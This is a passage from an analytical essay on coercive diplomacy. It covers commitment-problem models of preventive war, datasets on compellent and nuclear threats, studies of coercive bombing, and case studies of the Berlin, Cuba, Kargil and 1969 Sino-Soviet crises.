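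Success rates are therefore a poor measure of whether strength helps. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, criticized Sechser's data for implying that military weakness is "a key asset in coercive diplomacy". Advising a government to be weak would be absurd, but weaker states could still succeed more often in the data if strong states make bolder demands.

Some scholars doubt that reputation explains much. Treisman (2004) argued in *Rational Appeasement* that a state with several enemies and limited resources may deter the others better by appeasing one than by exhausting itself in a fight. Cebul and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that the target expects intolerable demands whatever it does, so it has no reason to concede now. They cite later work by Sechser, who found that targets resist more often when the challenger is close by, has been aggressive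 towards them before or can project power, but this finding fits both explanations. Pauly's cases count somewhat against reputation, since Saddam and Qaddafi conceded after learning how much their enemies already knew, which would make confessing less dangerous without making either leader look tougher.

Some demands fail even if the target believes both the threat and the assurance. Because *p* − *q* cannot exceed 1, a target will never give up something it values as much as everything the strikes would destroy. As Pauly writes, "Targets do not commit suicide for fear of death." A demand that a government give up power is usually of this kind, at least for its members, who may value their own survival above the country's losses.

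A smaller demand can have the same effect if the target thinks complying would leave it defenceless. Before the 2003 invasion, the Bush administration told Saddam to give up forbidden weapons but refused to promise that he could then stay in power. Iran's refusals in 2026 raise the question of whether it feared that complying would leave it defenceless.

### When power is about to shift

In these cases the target believes the threat but doubts the challenger's intentions. Fearon showed that a promise can be worthless even when both sides understand each other perfectly. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. One state has an even chance of winning, so it expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting now. It then learns that its rival is about to become much stronger, which will soon cut its own chance to 10%. Fighting would then be worth 10 − 10 = 0, so the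 rival could demand everything.

The rising state might promise to leave the declining state 40 in return for peace. But the rising state will soon expect 90 − 10 = 80 from a war, so it would then have no reason to honour a deal that gave it less. It can credibly promise the declining state 20 at most, and nothing obliges it to leave even that. Because of this commitment problem, the declining state does better by attacking now, even though both states would prefer a permanent 50–50 split to war.

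In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gave a general condition under which a shift in power leads to war. War follows if the shift raises what the rising state could get by fighting by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. In the example, the rising state's expected gain from war increases by 40, from 40 to 80, while peace saves only 20. If the same shift came in four steps of 10 percentage points, with a new bargain at each step, the rising state could credibly offer enough each time to keep the peace. The shift therefore has to be large and fast to cause war. A slow shift also gives the rising state time to hand over more while it is still weak.

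In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, whether or not it also fears that its rival will attack. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Some Americans proposed attacks on the Soviet Union in the 1940s and on China in the 1960s for similar reasons.

A concession can itself shift power. When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland in 1938, it also lost its border fortifications. Powell describes Fearon's result that a target never fights if each concession weakens it only slightly. Each time, the challenger demands just enough to leave the target indifferent between conceding and fighting. War comes only if a concession causes a sudden jump in the challenger's power, as handing over a mountain pass might. In Powell's version, if war would destroy a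 fifth of what is at stake, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. A patient challenger might therefore bring a target closer to surrender with many small demands than with one large one.

Powell explains surprise attacks in the same way, since a state that decides not to strike first gives its rival the chance to do so. If whichever side strikes first has a 65% chance of winning a prize worth 100, each expects 55 from striking first, after the costs of fighting, and no division of the prize can give both that much. Fearon doubts that this alone causes wars. He found no sign that European leaders reasoned this way even in July 1914, when they exaggerated the advantages of attacking first. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other disputes harder to settle.

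### War now or surrender later

The same model predicts surrender once the shift is over. In the example, a state whose chance of winning has already fallen to 10% gains nothing by fighting, so it accepts whatever the rising state demands. It would attack only if it saw the shift coming in time to act. A rising state therefore has a reason to hide its progress until it has a decisive lead, and then to reveal that lead.

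Debs and Monteiro point out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that big shifts in power often come from arms programmes that a state chooses to start. If rivals could detect such a programme in time, the threat of a preventive attack may deter the state from starting it. If they could not, the rivals may attack on suspicion and be wrong, as the United States was about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

Nuclear weapons change the calculation by making war far more destructive. If war would do 200 worth of damage to each side instead of 10, fighting now is worth −150 to the declining state, which is worse than a future in which it gets nothing, so on these numbers it should give way. It might still fight if it valued its independence at much more than 100, or if it could find a less damaging way to stop the shift, such as sabotage or a limited strike on the source of its rival's new strength. The LessWrong essay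 *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as states compete over advanced AI.

Critics say the standard models leave out too much. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that the models predict that rising states will avoid war and wait until they are stronger, yet Germany and Japan were rising when they went to war in the Second World War. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that a theory of war must also explain peace, and that existing versions of the commitment problem do not, because they do not explain how fighting removes the cause of the war. This objection matters for preventive strikes because bombing that only delays a rival's programme leaves the attacker facing the same choice again a few years later.

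### What makes a promise believable

A challenger can help reassure its target by keeping its demands fixed once the target starts to meet them. In August 1941 Japan's ambassador offered Washington significant concessions, and President Roosevelt responded by adding two conditions. Another deal seemed close in November, but the United States then made ten further demands. Pauly argues that this convinced Japan's leaders that the oil embargo would continue whatever they did, though he grants that no theory of coercion fully explains their decision to attack.

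A record of keeping bargains can also make a target less willing to resist. In the survey by Cebul and colleagues, some respondents read that China had respected an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more. The first group was about 13% less willing to resist and found China's threat just as believable. Keeping bargains is one of the few ways to lower *q* without lowering *p*. But a good record is not essential, since Iran signed its 2015 agreement only four years after Qaddafi's fall.

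Outside guarantors are less reliable between states than within them, because no guarantor can easily overrule a great power. In August 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in exchange for five detainees, with Qatar overseeing the money. Iran freed the detainees in September. In October Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the funds before Iran had used any of them.

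A rising state can also give away some of its new strength, which Fearon notes may be in its own interest if it prevents an attack. He interprets the old European practice of compensating rivals with territory this way. A state with a lead in AI would struggle to prove that it had shared all of its advances, whereas everyone can see a province change hands.

The target's own weapons may be its best assurance. Pauly expects threats between equals to be more reassuring than threats against the weak, because each side can punish the other for breaking a bargain. A nuclear-armed state that gives up a disputed island can still retaliate if the challenger makes further demands, so it can risk conceding. It has much more reason to refuse a demand for the weapons themselves. If the challenger became able to destroy those weapons in a first strike, *q* would rise along with *p*, even if the challenger's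 intentions had not changed.

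## The statistical record: how often threats and bombing produce concessions

If a state's greater strength makes its target more afraid both of refusing and of complying, theory alone cannot show whether threats from strong states work better than threats from weak ones. Political scientists have collected threats and counted how many worked, but their answers conflict, mainly because they count different things.

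### What goes into the main dataset

Much of this work uses Sechser's Militarized Compellent Threats dataset, which covers 1918 to 2001. Sechser counts a threat only if the challenger demands a material change and signals, in words or through visible military moves, that it will otherwise use force. He excludes Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning to the United States to stay out of North Korea, because American troops had not yet crossed the border and Zhou was asking for no change. He also excludes the warnings that Greece and Turkey exchanged in 1996 after planting flags on a disputed islet, because the other side could comply by doing nothing. He includes threats that look insincere in hindsight, because the insincerity may not have been clear at the time.

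The dataset counts each target as a separate episode, so the Soviet threat against Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956 appears twice. Some episodes have several challengers, so the 210 episodes contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. Territory was at issue in 59% of the episodes and a change of leadership in 11%. Episodes were most frequent from 1935 to 1939, when Germany and Japan were expanding. One major power threatened another in only 20 of the 242 pairs, so the dataset mostly covers threats against smaller states.

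Sechser does not credit a threat with changes that happened for other reasons. Iran released its American embassy hostages in 1981, but the American threat of force had faded by then, so he counts the threat as a failure. The results of his simplest comparisons, which treat full compliance as success, are as follows.

| Threats in which the challenger ... | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| spent more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 | 36% |
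| spent less | 28 of 47 | 60% |
| had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 6 of 33 | 18% |
| had no such advantage | 81 of 177 | 46% |
| made a show of force | 81 of 162 | 50% |
| made none | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| was a democracy | 26 of 65 | 40% |
| was not | 61 of 145 | 42% |

In the top half of the table, stronger challengers succeed less often, but Sechser warns that such comparisons cannot replace an analysis that considers several factors at once. Costly signalling would predict the gap for shows of force, though challengers may also mobilise mainly over things they already intend to fight for. The advantage that Fearon expected democracies to have does not appear in the table.

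### Nuclear weapons and success rates

Sechser and Fuhrmann used the same threats to test whether nuclear weapons help a challenger. In *Standoffs* they apply the strictest of their three definitions of success, full compliance without the use of force. About 50 of the 242 challengers had nuclear weapons, and ten of those (20%) succeeded, compared with 32% of challengers without them. The success rate was 16% when only the challenger had nuclear weapons.

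Nuclear states differ from other states in many ways, so Sechser and Fuhrmann then adjusted for conventional strength, the stakes, earlier conflict between the two sides and shows of force. The estimated success rates became 29% for nuclear challengers and 41% for other challengers, a gap that chance could explain. They also found no benefit from having more warheads, either in total or relative to the opponent. These results don't prove that nuclear weapons give no advantage, because the data include only ten successes by nuclear states and the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect.

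Those ten successes come from seven crises, and the challenger hinted at a nuclear attack in only two of them, Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962. The others include the Western demand in 1994 that Bosnian Serb forces pull their heavy guns back from Sarajevo. The failures include American attempts to free the crew of the USS *Pueblo* from North Korea and the hostages in Tehran, although releasing them would have done little harm to North Korea's or Iran's security.

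Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, explain the pattern with two conditions that nuclear weapons don't meet. Threats are more likely to work if the challenger can credibly threaten to seize the thing in dispute, and if carrying out the threat would do the challenger little harm.

Their book also examines 19 crises in which a state might have attempted nuclear coercion. Downes and Glaser point out that only about half a dozen remain after removing those with no nuclear compellence or only deterrent threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear compellence worked in two of those, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Soviet–Chinese border crisis of 1969, though they call the Soviet success "feeble". These two exceptions make up about a third of the remaining cases.

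### The case for nuclear superiority

Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion from different data. He studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, covering 52 pairings of states, and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. Beardsley and Victor Asal found that nuclear states tend to prevail over non-nuclear ones, but that the advantage shrinks or disappears when both sides have nuclear weapons.

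Both studies used the International Crisis Behavior database, in which a state can win a crisis without extracting a concession. Sechser and Fuhrmann cite an estimate that about 85% of its crisis observations contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers used American transport aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo. The database lists this as a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, which had only denounced the operation. Scholars who side with Kroenig assume that nuclear weapons affect every crisis that involves a nuclear state, even if nobody mentions them. That may be true of some crises, but the Soviet Union does not appear to have conceded anything in the Congo.

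In *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014), a post on the political science website Good Authority, Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger then analyzed the threats Sechser had studied. They agreed that success rates since 1945 hardly differ: non-nuclear challengers succeeded in 16 of 69 attempts (23%) and nuclear-armed ones in 10 of 49 (20%). But they also divided the successes by the number of opportunities to make a threat. Nuclear states made a threat about once in every 1,000 opportunities and other states about once in 16,000, so nuclear states succeeded once in about 5,000 opportunities and other states once in 69,000.

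The contrast was just as sharp when they looked only at pairs of states that included a nuclear power. The state with the nuclear advantage made 49 threats and the other state made three. Only one of those three counts as a success. It was Turkey's supposed threat against Britain over Cyprus in 1963, and Kroenig, Noel and Krieger found no evidence that Turkey had made it.

Dividing by opportunities has its own problem, because most of the opportunities must involve states that had no quarrel or no means of reaching each other. Sixty-nine threats at a rate of one in 16,000 imply about 1.1 million opportunities. Nuclear powers tend to have long-range forces and interests far from home, so they would probably make more threats than other states even without nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for other factors that lead to crises and found that nuclear states were no more likely than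 others to make threats.

Kroenig, Noel and Krieger also stress that no nuclear state ever tried to compel one with a larger arsenal. But very few states have a larger arsenal than any given nuclear state. If each pair counts as one opportunity a year, a dozen pairs over 50 years would provide only 600 opportunities. At the usual rate of one threat per 1,000 opportunities, the most likely number of threats is zero, even if governments ignored the nuclear balance.

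The political scientist David Logan later re-examined the models on both sides. According to *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*, an article on the US Air Force's Air University website, he found little evidence that the nuclear balance affects the outcome of crises or compellent threats. The dispute continues because it bears on how many weapons to build. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue against theorists who want the United States to seek superiority so that it can make China and Russia back down.

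### How a success rate can mislead

Disputes that lead to threats are not typical disputes, so even an accurate count of every threat can give a false picture of power. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Strong challengers | Weak challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 100 | 100 |
| Target gives way before any threat | 60 | 5 |
| Challenger lets the matter drop | 0 | 75 |
| Challenger makes a threat | 40 | 20 |
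| Target then complies without a fight | 12 | 10 |
| Target complies after a limited strike | 14 | 1 |

If a researcher counts only peaceful compliance with explicit threats, strong challengers succeed 30% of the time and weak ones 50%. If compliance after a limited strike also counts, the rates are 65% for strong challengers and 55% for weak ones. Across all the disputes, strong challengers get what they want in 86 of 100 cases and weak ones in 16.

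Real cases change categories in the same way. In 1968 the Soviet Union demanded that Czechoslovakia reverse its political reforms, and Czechoslovakia complied after Soviet forces moved in. Sechser's article lists this as a success because Czechoslovakia eventually complied in full. *Standoffs* lists it as a failure because the Soviet Union had to use force. Sechser and Fuhrmann repeated their analysis with the looser definitions and still found no nuclear advantage, so such coding choices probably do not explain their disagreement with Kroenig.

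Selection is harder to rule out. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for non-nuclear challengers, which is evidence against the possibility that nuclear states fail more often because they choose harder disputes. Their result also held in a model that estimates the chance of a threat and the chance of its success together. But nobody has a list of silent concessions, so such a model can correct for them only to the extent that the factors in it predict when they happen.

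Downes and Glaser doubt that states often concede silently, before a nuclear threat is made. A target would expect a nuclear threat only over something important, and historians would notice a concession of that size. The target also has good reason to wait, since the threat may never come, and if it does, the target can usually still concede. This reasoning is less convincing for conventional power. A weak state may give way to a strong neighbour on dozens of small matters without anyone recording a dispute.

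### Ten nuclear threats

Nuclear-armed challengers in these studies usually made no nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser found one in only 12% of Sechser and Fuhrmann's pairs with a nuclear-armed challenger, and in 17% of Kroenig's. They therefore made their own list of cases that included both a demand for change and an explicit or implied threat to use a nuclear weapon, and found ten since 1945.

Three of the ten threats worked, a success rate of 30%. The United States succeeded against Japan in 1945 and against the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China succeeded in 1969. Ten cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If they were random draws from a larger set of possible threats, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Two of the threats were so muddled that Downes and Glaser say they barely qualify, and dropping them would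 raise the rate to 38%.

Their explanation of the pattern is more useful than the rate. When a target knows that a dispute could turn nuclear, it can back out early if it is weak or does not care enough. The states that stay in tend to be evenly matched when weapons and determination are considered together. The nuclear balance therefore no longer predicts which side will give way, even though it influenced which states stayed in. By then, the outcome depends on how convincingly each side signals its determination during the crisis.

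A target that did not expect a nuclear threat had no chance to back out beforehand, so the balance of weapons should affect its response. Downes and Glaser see some element of surprise in four of the ten threats. Two of those four succeeded, compared with one of the other six. In the two surprise cases they count as failures, the target did what the challenger wanted, but very likely for reasons other than the threat. Ten cases are too few to establish the theory, but the pattern is in the direction it predicts. The published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026, *Security Studies*), keeps the distinction between the two paths.

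### Does bombing work better than threatening?

Sechser leaves out threats between states already at war, so his data cannot show whether a target that refused a threat will concede once bombing starts. The standard work on that question, Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996), analysed more than thirty air campaigns, including those against Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Pape concluded that bombing coerces when it defeats the enemy's military strategy, and that attacks on the economy, the population or the leadership rarely succeed.

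In the rule for conceding, punishment raises *D*, the damage from refusing, while denial lowers *C*, the cost of conceding. This might explain denial's advantage, because a government gives up little by handing over what it is about to lose anyway. If a province is worth 10 to the target government, and bombing has left that government only a 20% chance of keeping it, *C* is about 2.

Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, tested the idea on every attempt to coerce by air power that they could identify between 1917 and 1999. Of the 53 attempts, 19 succeeded (36%). The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quoted this figure while the United States was considering strikes on Syria. Attempts were more likely to succeed when the target's military was vulnerable, but civilian vulnerability made no difference. This supports Pape, although the two studies cover many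 of the same wars, so they are not independent tests.

Pape sorted air strategies into punishment, denial, decapitation (attacks on the leadership) and risk (raising the damage step by step). Critics soon objected that this scheme was too mechanical, according to an article on the defence website War on the Rocks. A single campaign can combine several of the strategies. Wrecking a railway, for instance, may cut off supplies to both an army and a city.

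An Air University essay with the same title as Pape's book, *Bombing to Win*, argues that denial failed against Germany, which surrendered only after the Red Army had taken Berlin. Coercion is supposed to produce surrender before total defeat. Denial can therefore fail, but the case doesn't support punishment either, since Germany also held out while its cities burned.

Even when a bombed government gives in, the reason may be unclear. NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999 before Slobodan Milošević accepted its terms over Kosovo. Byman and Waxman, then at RAND, noted that sceptics about air power instead credited the threat of a ground invasion, Russia's failure to back Serbia or the revival of the Kosovo Liberation Army. Studies can also classify the case differently. *Standoffs* lists the threat before the bombing as a failure because Serbia defied it, while a study of air campaigns could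 list the bombing as a success.

Pape later conceded in *Æther*, an Air Force journal, that technology may have changed the balance between air and ground forces. Pape argued that air power can now do most of the fighting in some circumstances, but by hitting the enemy's forces in the field, not its political and economic centres. If so, better sensors and faster targeting would help a challenger mainly where there is an army to hit, and less where it wants a government to give up something that no army is guarding.

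Coercive bombing remains appealing despite its mixed record. The Hoover Institution's *Does Coercive Bombing Work?* (2026) notes that air power has arguably made coercion more attractive to wealthy democracies that worry about casualties, because it seems to require little sacrifice or commitment. But when bombing requires little sacrifice, the target learns little from it about how much the attacker would endure to get its way. A companion essay from Hoover, *Does Attacking Civilian Infrastructure Weaken Or Strengthen A Hostile Regime And Population?*, warns that historical cases offer no universal answers and that outcomes depend on the details of each case.

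### When the capability is new

These datasets contain very few sudden leaps in power. The clearest is the American atomic bomb, and the only country it took completely by surprise was Japan, which was already losing a war and could not retaliate in kind. Threats between nuclear-armed states are also scarce. Kroenig, Noel and Krieger's table in Good Authority lists only seven compellent ones from 1945 to 2001. The data include no case of a nuclear power facing a rival that had suddenly become able to destroy its missiles, so no statistical method can use them to estimate how it would respond.

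Researchers measure power by warheads, military spending or an index of national resources. Software that could locate hidden missile launchers or paralyse a command network might not change any of these measures, so a future dataset could record two states as equally powerful even if only one had such software.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's two conditions give some reason to expect a new capability to do better than nuclear weapons have. A conventional force that could take a disputed island quickly and with few losses would meet both. But most challengers in Sechser's data already outspent their targets, and many could presumably have seized what they wanted. They still won full compliance only 36% of the time.

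Downes and Glaser's theory implies that a new weapon should have its clearest effect the first time a challenger reveals it, when the target has had no chance to avoid the dispute. Once other states know about the weapon, the most frightened will concede early or stay out of the challenger's way, and only the determined will let a dispute reach the point of a threat. A researcher might then find that threats backed by the weapon had a low success rate, even though it had made many states willing to give up more.

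## Crises between nuclear-armed states: Berlin, Cuba, Kargil and after

Threats between nuclear-armed states are too rare for statistics to show why some work, but historians can study individual crises closely. For a few, they have recordings or notes of what leaders said while deciding. In *Threading the Needle*, Tyler Bowen of the US Naval War College uses these crises to examine when the prospect of conventional defeat can make a nuclear-armed state give way.

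Scholars had disagreed about whether a conventional victory gives a state leverage over a nuclear-armed opponent. Some argued that it gives little, because the loser can always escalate, so troops coerce mainly as tripwires. In the Texas National Security Review podcast interview *Conventional Options Theory in the New Nuclear Era* (2026), Bowen gives the example of the 10,000 to 12,000 Allied soldiers in West Berlin. They could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have obliged NATO to react violently. Others argued that the fear of nuclear war protects a state that wins a small conventional fight, because the loser is afraid to widen it. Under Bowen's conventional options theory, such a victory gives the challenger leverage only if the victory meets two conditions.

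### The two conditions

The first condition is that the challenger has an effective limited conventional option. Bowen distinguishes four kinds of limit. An operation can stay inside a geographical boundary, avoid certain targets (such as the submarine bases and mobile missiles that the other side needs for retaliation), use only some of the available forces, or end quickly. Such limits make accidents and unauthorised launches less likely, and they suggest to the target that the challenger is not trying to overthrow it. But the challenger must be able to win within the limits, because otherwise the target can stay put.

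If it can, the target has to concede or escalate, and may threaten to use a small nuclear weapon to avoid conceding. The challenger therefore also needs a strong second-strike capability. A target that could destroy most of the challenger's nuclear weapons in a first strike can make its threat believable, but this is much harder for a target that expects devastating retaliation whatever it does.

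Bowen expects few challengers to succeed, because every limit makes it harder to win. The target can also tighten the limits. Pakistan's nuclear posture, for example, is to disperse its weapons early in a crisis and let lower-level commanders use them, so an attacker has to be more careful about what it hits.

To test the theory, Bowen looked for crises in which one nuclear power made a demand of another and backed it with a threat of conventional force. Thirteen threats, from ten crises between 1958 and the war in Ukraine, relied at least partly on the prospect of a limited conventional victory. Bowen counts a threat as successful if the target conceded the main demand. Five of the 13 (38%) succeeded, and in all five the challenger met both conditions. Bowen examines two pairs of cases in detail.

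| Challenger and demand | Effective limited option? | Strong second strike? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1999: Pakistan must leave the posts it seized near Kargil | Yes | Yes | Pakistan withdrew |
| India, 2001–02: Pakistan must stop supporting militants and hand over 20 men | No | Yes | Pakistan made promises and kept some of them |
| Soviet Union, 1958–61: Western forces must leave West Berlin | Yes | No | They stayed |
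| United States, 1962: the Soviet Union must remove its missiles from Cuba | Partly | Yes | The missiles left |

### Kargil and Operation Parakram

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Early the next year, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied empty Indian outposts in the mountains near Kargil. By May they had advanced 8 to 12 kilometres and overlooked a highway that supplied Indian troops. Pakistan seems to have expected that India would be unable to retake the heights and unwilling to widen the war, and that other governments would then step in to stop the fighting.

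India's government ordered its forces to stay on their own side of the line. It used only infantry at first, and when it let the air force join on 25 May, it told the pilots not to cross either. The first assault on Tololing, an important ridge, failed. V. P. Malik, who commanded India's army, later wrote that India came closest to expanding the conflict during this period of defeats. Indian troops then took the ridge in June and another key height, Tiger Hill, on 4 July. That day Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, met President Clinton in Washington and agreed to withdraw the remaining soldiers. Analysts estimate that each country had about eight nuclear warheads, and Pakistan could not have destroyed all of India's.

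In December 2001 members of two militant groups based in Pakistan attacked India's parliament. India demanded that Pakistan extradite 20 wanted men, shut training camps and stop militants from entering Indian-held Kashmir. It backed these demands with Operation Parakram, a mobilisation of more than 500,000 troops, but it had no quick way to win. To raid the camps, commandos would have needed a helicopter that could fly low over rough ground at night, and Raja Menon, a retired Indian admiral, pointed out that the armed forces could not find one. India's main attacking forces were based far from the border, and Pakistan had fortified a long line of canals. India would have needed at least four to six weeks to seize even small pieces of territory. By January 2002 Pakistan's own troops were in place and officers at its military headquarters had relaxed. India began withdrawing its troops in October.

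The Kargil and 2002 crises are useful to compare because they involved the same countries, the same dispute over Kashmir and much the same balance of forces. If nuclear superiority helped India at Kargil, as Kroenig thinks, it should also have helped in 2002.

The demands were very different, however. In 1999 India wanted mountain posts that its soldiers were already retaking. In 2002 it wanted Pakistan's government to police militants on Pakistani soil, which India could not have achieved by raiding or capturing a strip of land. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that threats work better when the challenger could seize the thing in dispute, and this explains both outcomes about as well as Bowen's argument does. Much of the Kargil campaign was also brute force, so only the posts that Pakistan gave up without a fight are evidence of coercion.

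American pressure complicates both cases. Preble and Ruiz stress that Pakistan left Kargil under pressure from Washington, after world opinion had turned against it and its military position had collapsed. They add that many relevant Indian and Pakistani records remain classified, so nobody can say with confidence how much each factor mattered.

Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, describe the 2001–02 crisis between India and Pakistan as a contest for American support. Washington needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and Secretary of State Colin Powell assured Pakistan as early as December 2001 that India would not attack. That assurance gave Pakistan less reason to concede. But it can't fully explain Pakistan's response, because Pakistani intelligence thought an attack was almost inevitable after militants killed 31 people at Kaluchak, in Indian-held Kashmir,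 in May 2002.

Operation Parakram's failure is also debatable. Pakistan's ruler, Pervez Musharraf, banned both militant groups in January 2002 and promised in June to stop infiltration, concessions that Pakistan could easily reverse. He kept the promise only in part and never handed over the 20 men, so Bowen codes the threat as a failure. It could be a success under Sechser and Fuhrmann's loosest definition, by which meeting any demand is enough.

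### Berlin

In November 1958 and again in June 1961, Nikita Khrushchev demanded that the United States, Britain and France leave West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. He had good reason to think he could take the city. Under a 1954 American policy paper, if Soviet forces seriously opposed American units trying to reach Berlin, the United States would send no reinforcements and would resort to general war.

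The Soviet Union was struggling to build weapons that could reach the United States, and in 1961 it had only four operational launch sites for intercontinental missiles. American presidents used nuclear threats to make up for their weakness around Berlin. Eisenhower told his advisers to warn Moscow that "our whole stack is in play". In April 1961 Khrushchev told an American columnist that no Western statesman was stupid enough to start a war over the city. Kennedy then vowed in a speech to defend it, and by August Khrushchev was warning his allies that the Americans might go to war over it. He dropped his ultimatum and built the Berlin Wall, which stopped East Germans from leaving but left the Western troops where they were.

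Bowen accepts that American nuclear superiority mattered here, but only as a last resort for a defender about to lose the conventional battle. He disputes the broader claim that the nuclear balance decides crises, asking why Khrushchev issued an ultimatum at all when his arsenal was inferior. The same objection could apply to conventional options theory, which requires a strong second-strike capability that Khrushchev also lacked. Khrushchev knew his long-range forces were weak, so he probably hoped that Western leaders cared too little about Berlin to risk a war.

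### Why Khrushchev removed the missiles from Cuba

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, partly to pressure the United States over Berlin. After American officials discovered them in October, Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles, and prepared air strikes and an invasion. Historians and political scientists still disagree about why Khrushchev complied.

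Bowen credits the outcome of the Cuban crisis to American conventional strength around the island. One Soviet commander in Cuba recalled that the Americans had a ten-to-one advantage and that only tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, could have repelled a full assault. Khrushchev did not want to use them, and he angrily rejected a suggestion to retaliate against Berlin.

The timing of Khrushchev's offers is the best evidence for this explanation. On 26 October, when Soviet intelligence indicated that an invasion was imminent, he offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A day passed without an attack, and he decided that the Americans would not dare. He then publicly asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey as well. That evening the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, told the Soviet ambassador that preparations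 for an attack were moving fast, and Khrushchev rushed to accept a deal.

Others credit American nuclear superiority for the Soviet retreat over Cuba. Douglas Dillon, Kennedy's treasury secretary, said that it was "what made the Russians back off". A Pentagon adviser estimated during the crisis that the United States would still have at least 483 nuclear weapons after an all-out Soviet attack. But the nuclear balance cannot explain why Khrushchev's demands changed between 26 and 28 October, because it stayed the same. American superiority may still have made him less willing to answer an American invasion of Cuba with nuclear weapons.

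Preble and Ruiz argue that Kennedy did not feel he had nuclear superiority. On the first day of discussions he asked what difference the missiles in Cuba made, since the Soviets already had "enough to blow us up now anyway". He later said that the missiles in Cuba alone would have substantially deterred him. In their account, both leaders came to fear nuclear war and hurried to find a way out. This fear helps explain why both made concessions, but not why Khrushchev gave up the missiles when Kennedy could have learned to live with them.

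Khrushchev also won concessions. Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and, privately, that it would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within months. The Jupiters were obsolete, and President Kennedy had told his advisers that any rational person would consider a trade very fair. He kept the missile deal secret even from Vice President Lyndon Johnson. Preble and Ruiz argue that by hiding it, Kennedy created a legend that the Soviets had surrendered, which distorted American policy for decades.

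The threat and the offer reached Khrushchev in the same message, so nobody can fully separate their effects. An example with invented numbers shows how each could have been necessary. Suppose Khrushchev rates the harm from withdrawing at 50 and the harm from an invasion at 100, and he puts the chance of invasion at 50% if he refuses and 20% if he complies. Complying lowers the expected harm from invasion by only 30, which is less than the harm from withdrawing, so he refuses. If the promise not to invade cuts the chance of invasion after he complies to 5%, the reduction grows to 45, which is still not enough. If the Jupiter trade also lowers the harm from withdrawing to 40, he accepts.

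Cuba also fits the first condition awkwardly. Bowen calls the American option "somewhat limited", because the fighting could have stayed in the Caribbean. But the air strikes would have hit nuclear missile sites, and Kennedy feared that Moscow would respond by seizing Berlin, which he thought would force him to use nuclear weapons. By 27 October he was willing to accept the missile trade in public if nothing else worked. The Americans also did not know that the island held tactical nuclear weapons. A researcher who judged the option by its real dangers might code it as not limited at all, and the theory would then have predicted that the threat would fail.

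The crisis could also have escalated to the use of nuclear weapons. On 27 October American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. According to Preble and Ruiz, its captain thought war had begun and ordered the crew to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a more senior officer who happened to be on board, refused to consent.

### The border crisis of 1969

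In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island and killed 31 of them. As clashes spread along the border, the Soviet Union tried to frighten China into talks. It broadcast threats in Mandarin, and in August a KGB officer in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear installations.

Preble and Ruiz report that China took the threat more seriously after the head of the CIA revealed that Moscow had been sounding out foreign governments. These approaches may have seemed more convincing because they were not addressed to Beijing. But Michael Gerson, who studied the crisis, found no evidence that Moscow ever seriously considered a nuclear strike, and concluded that the approaches were part of the campaign to push China into negotiations (cited in Perkovich, *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats'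 in the Twenty-First Century*, 2026).

China agreed to talk in September. Kroenig counts this as a success for nuclear superiority, while Preble and Ruiz point out that China conceded nothing of substance and that the border dispute outlasted the Soviet Union. They disagree mostly about what Moscow wanted. Bowen lists its demand as getting China to the negotiating table, which China met.

Chinese leaders still felt unsafe after complying. In October, with talks about to begin, they suspected that the plane bringing the Soviet negotiators might be carrying nuclear weapons. Mao and other leaders left the capital, and China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. Chinese leaders had come to believe the Soviet threat but not the assurance that they would be safe if they complied, which made an accidental war more likely even after China had begun to give way.

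### What thirteen threats can establish

Thirteen threats, like Downes and Glaser's ten, are too few for a precise success rate. The true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 68%. Even that range assumes that the threats are independent, but the list counts the outcome at Kargil twice, as India's success and as Pakistan's failure to keep its gains. The list also includes two threats over Ukraine whose outcomes were still undecided when Bowen wrote.

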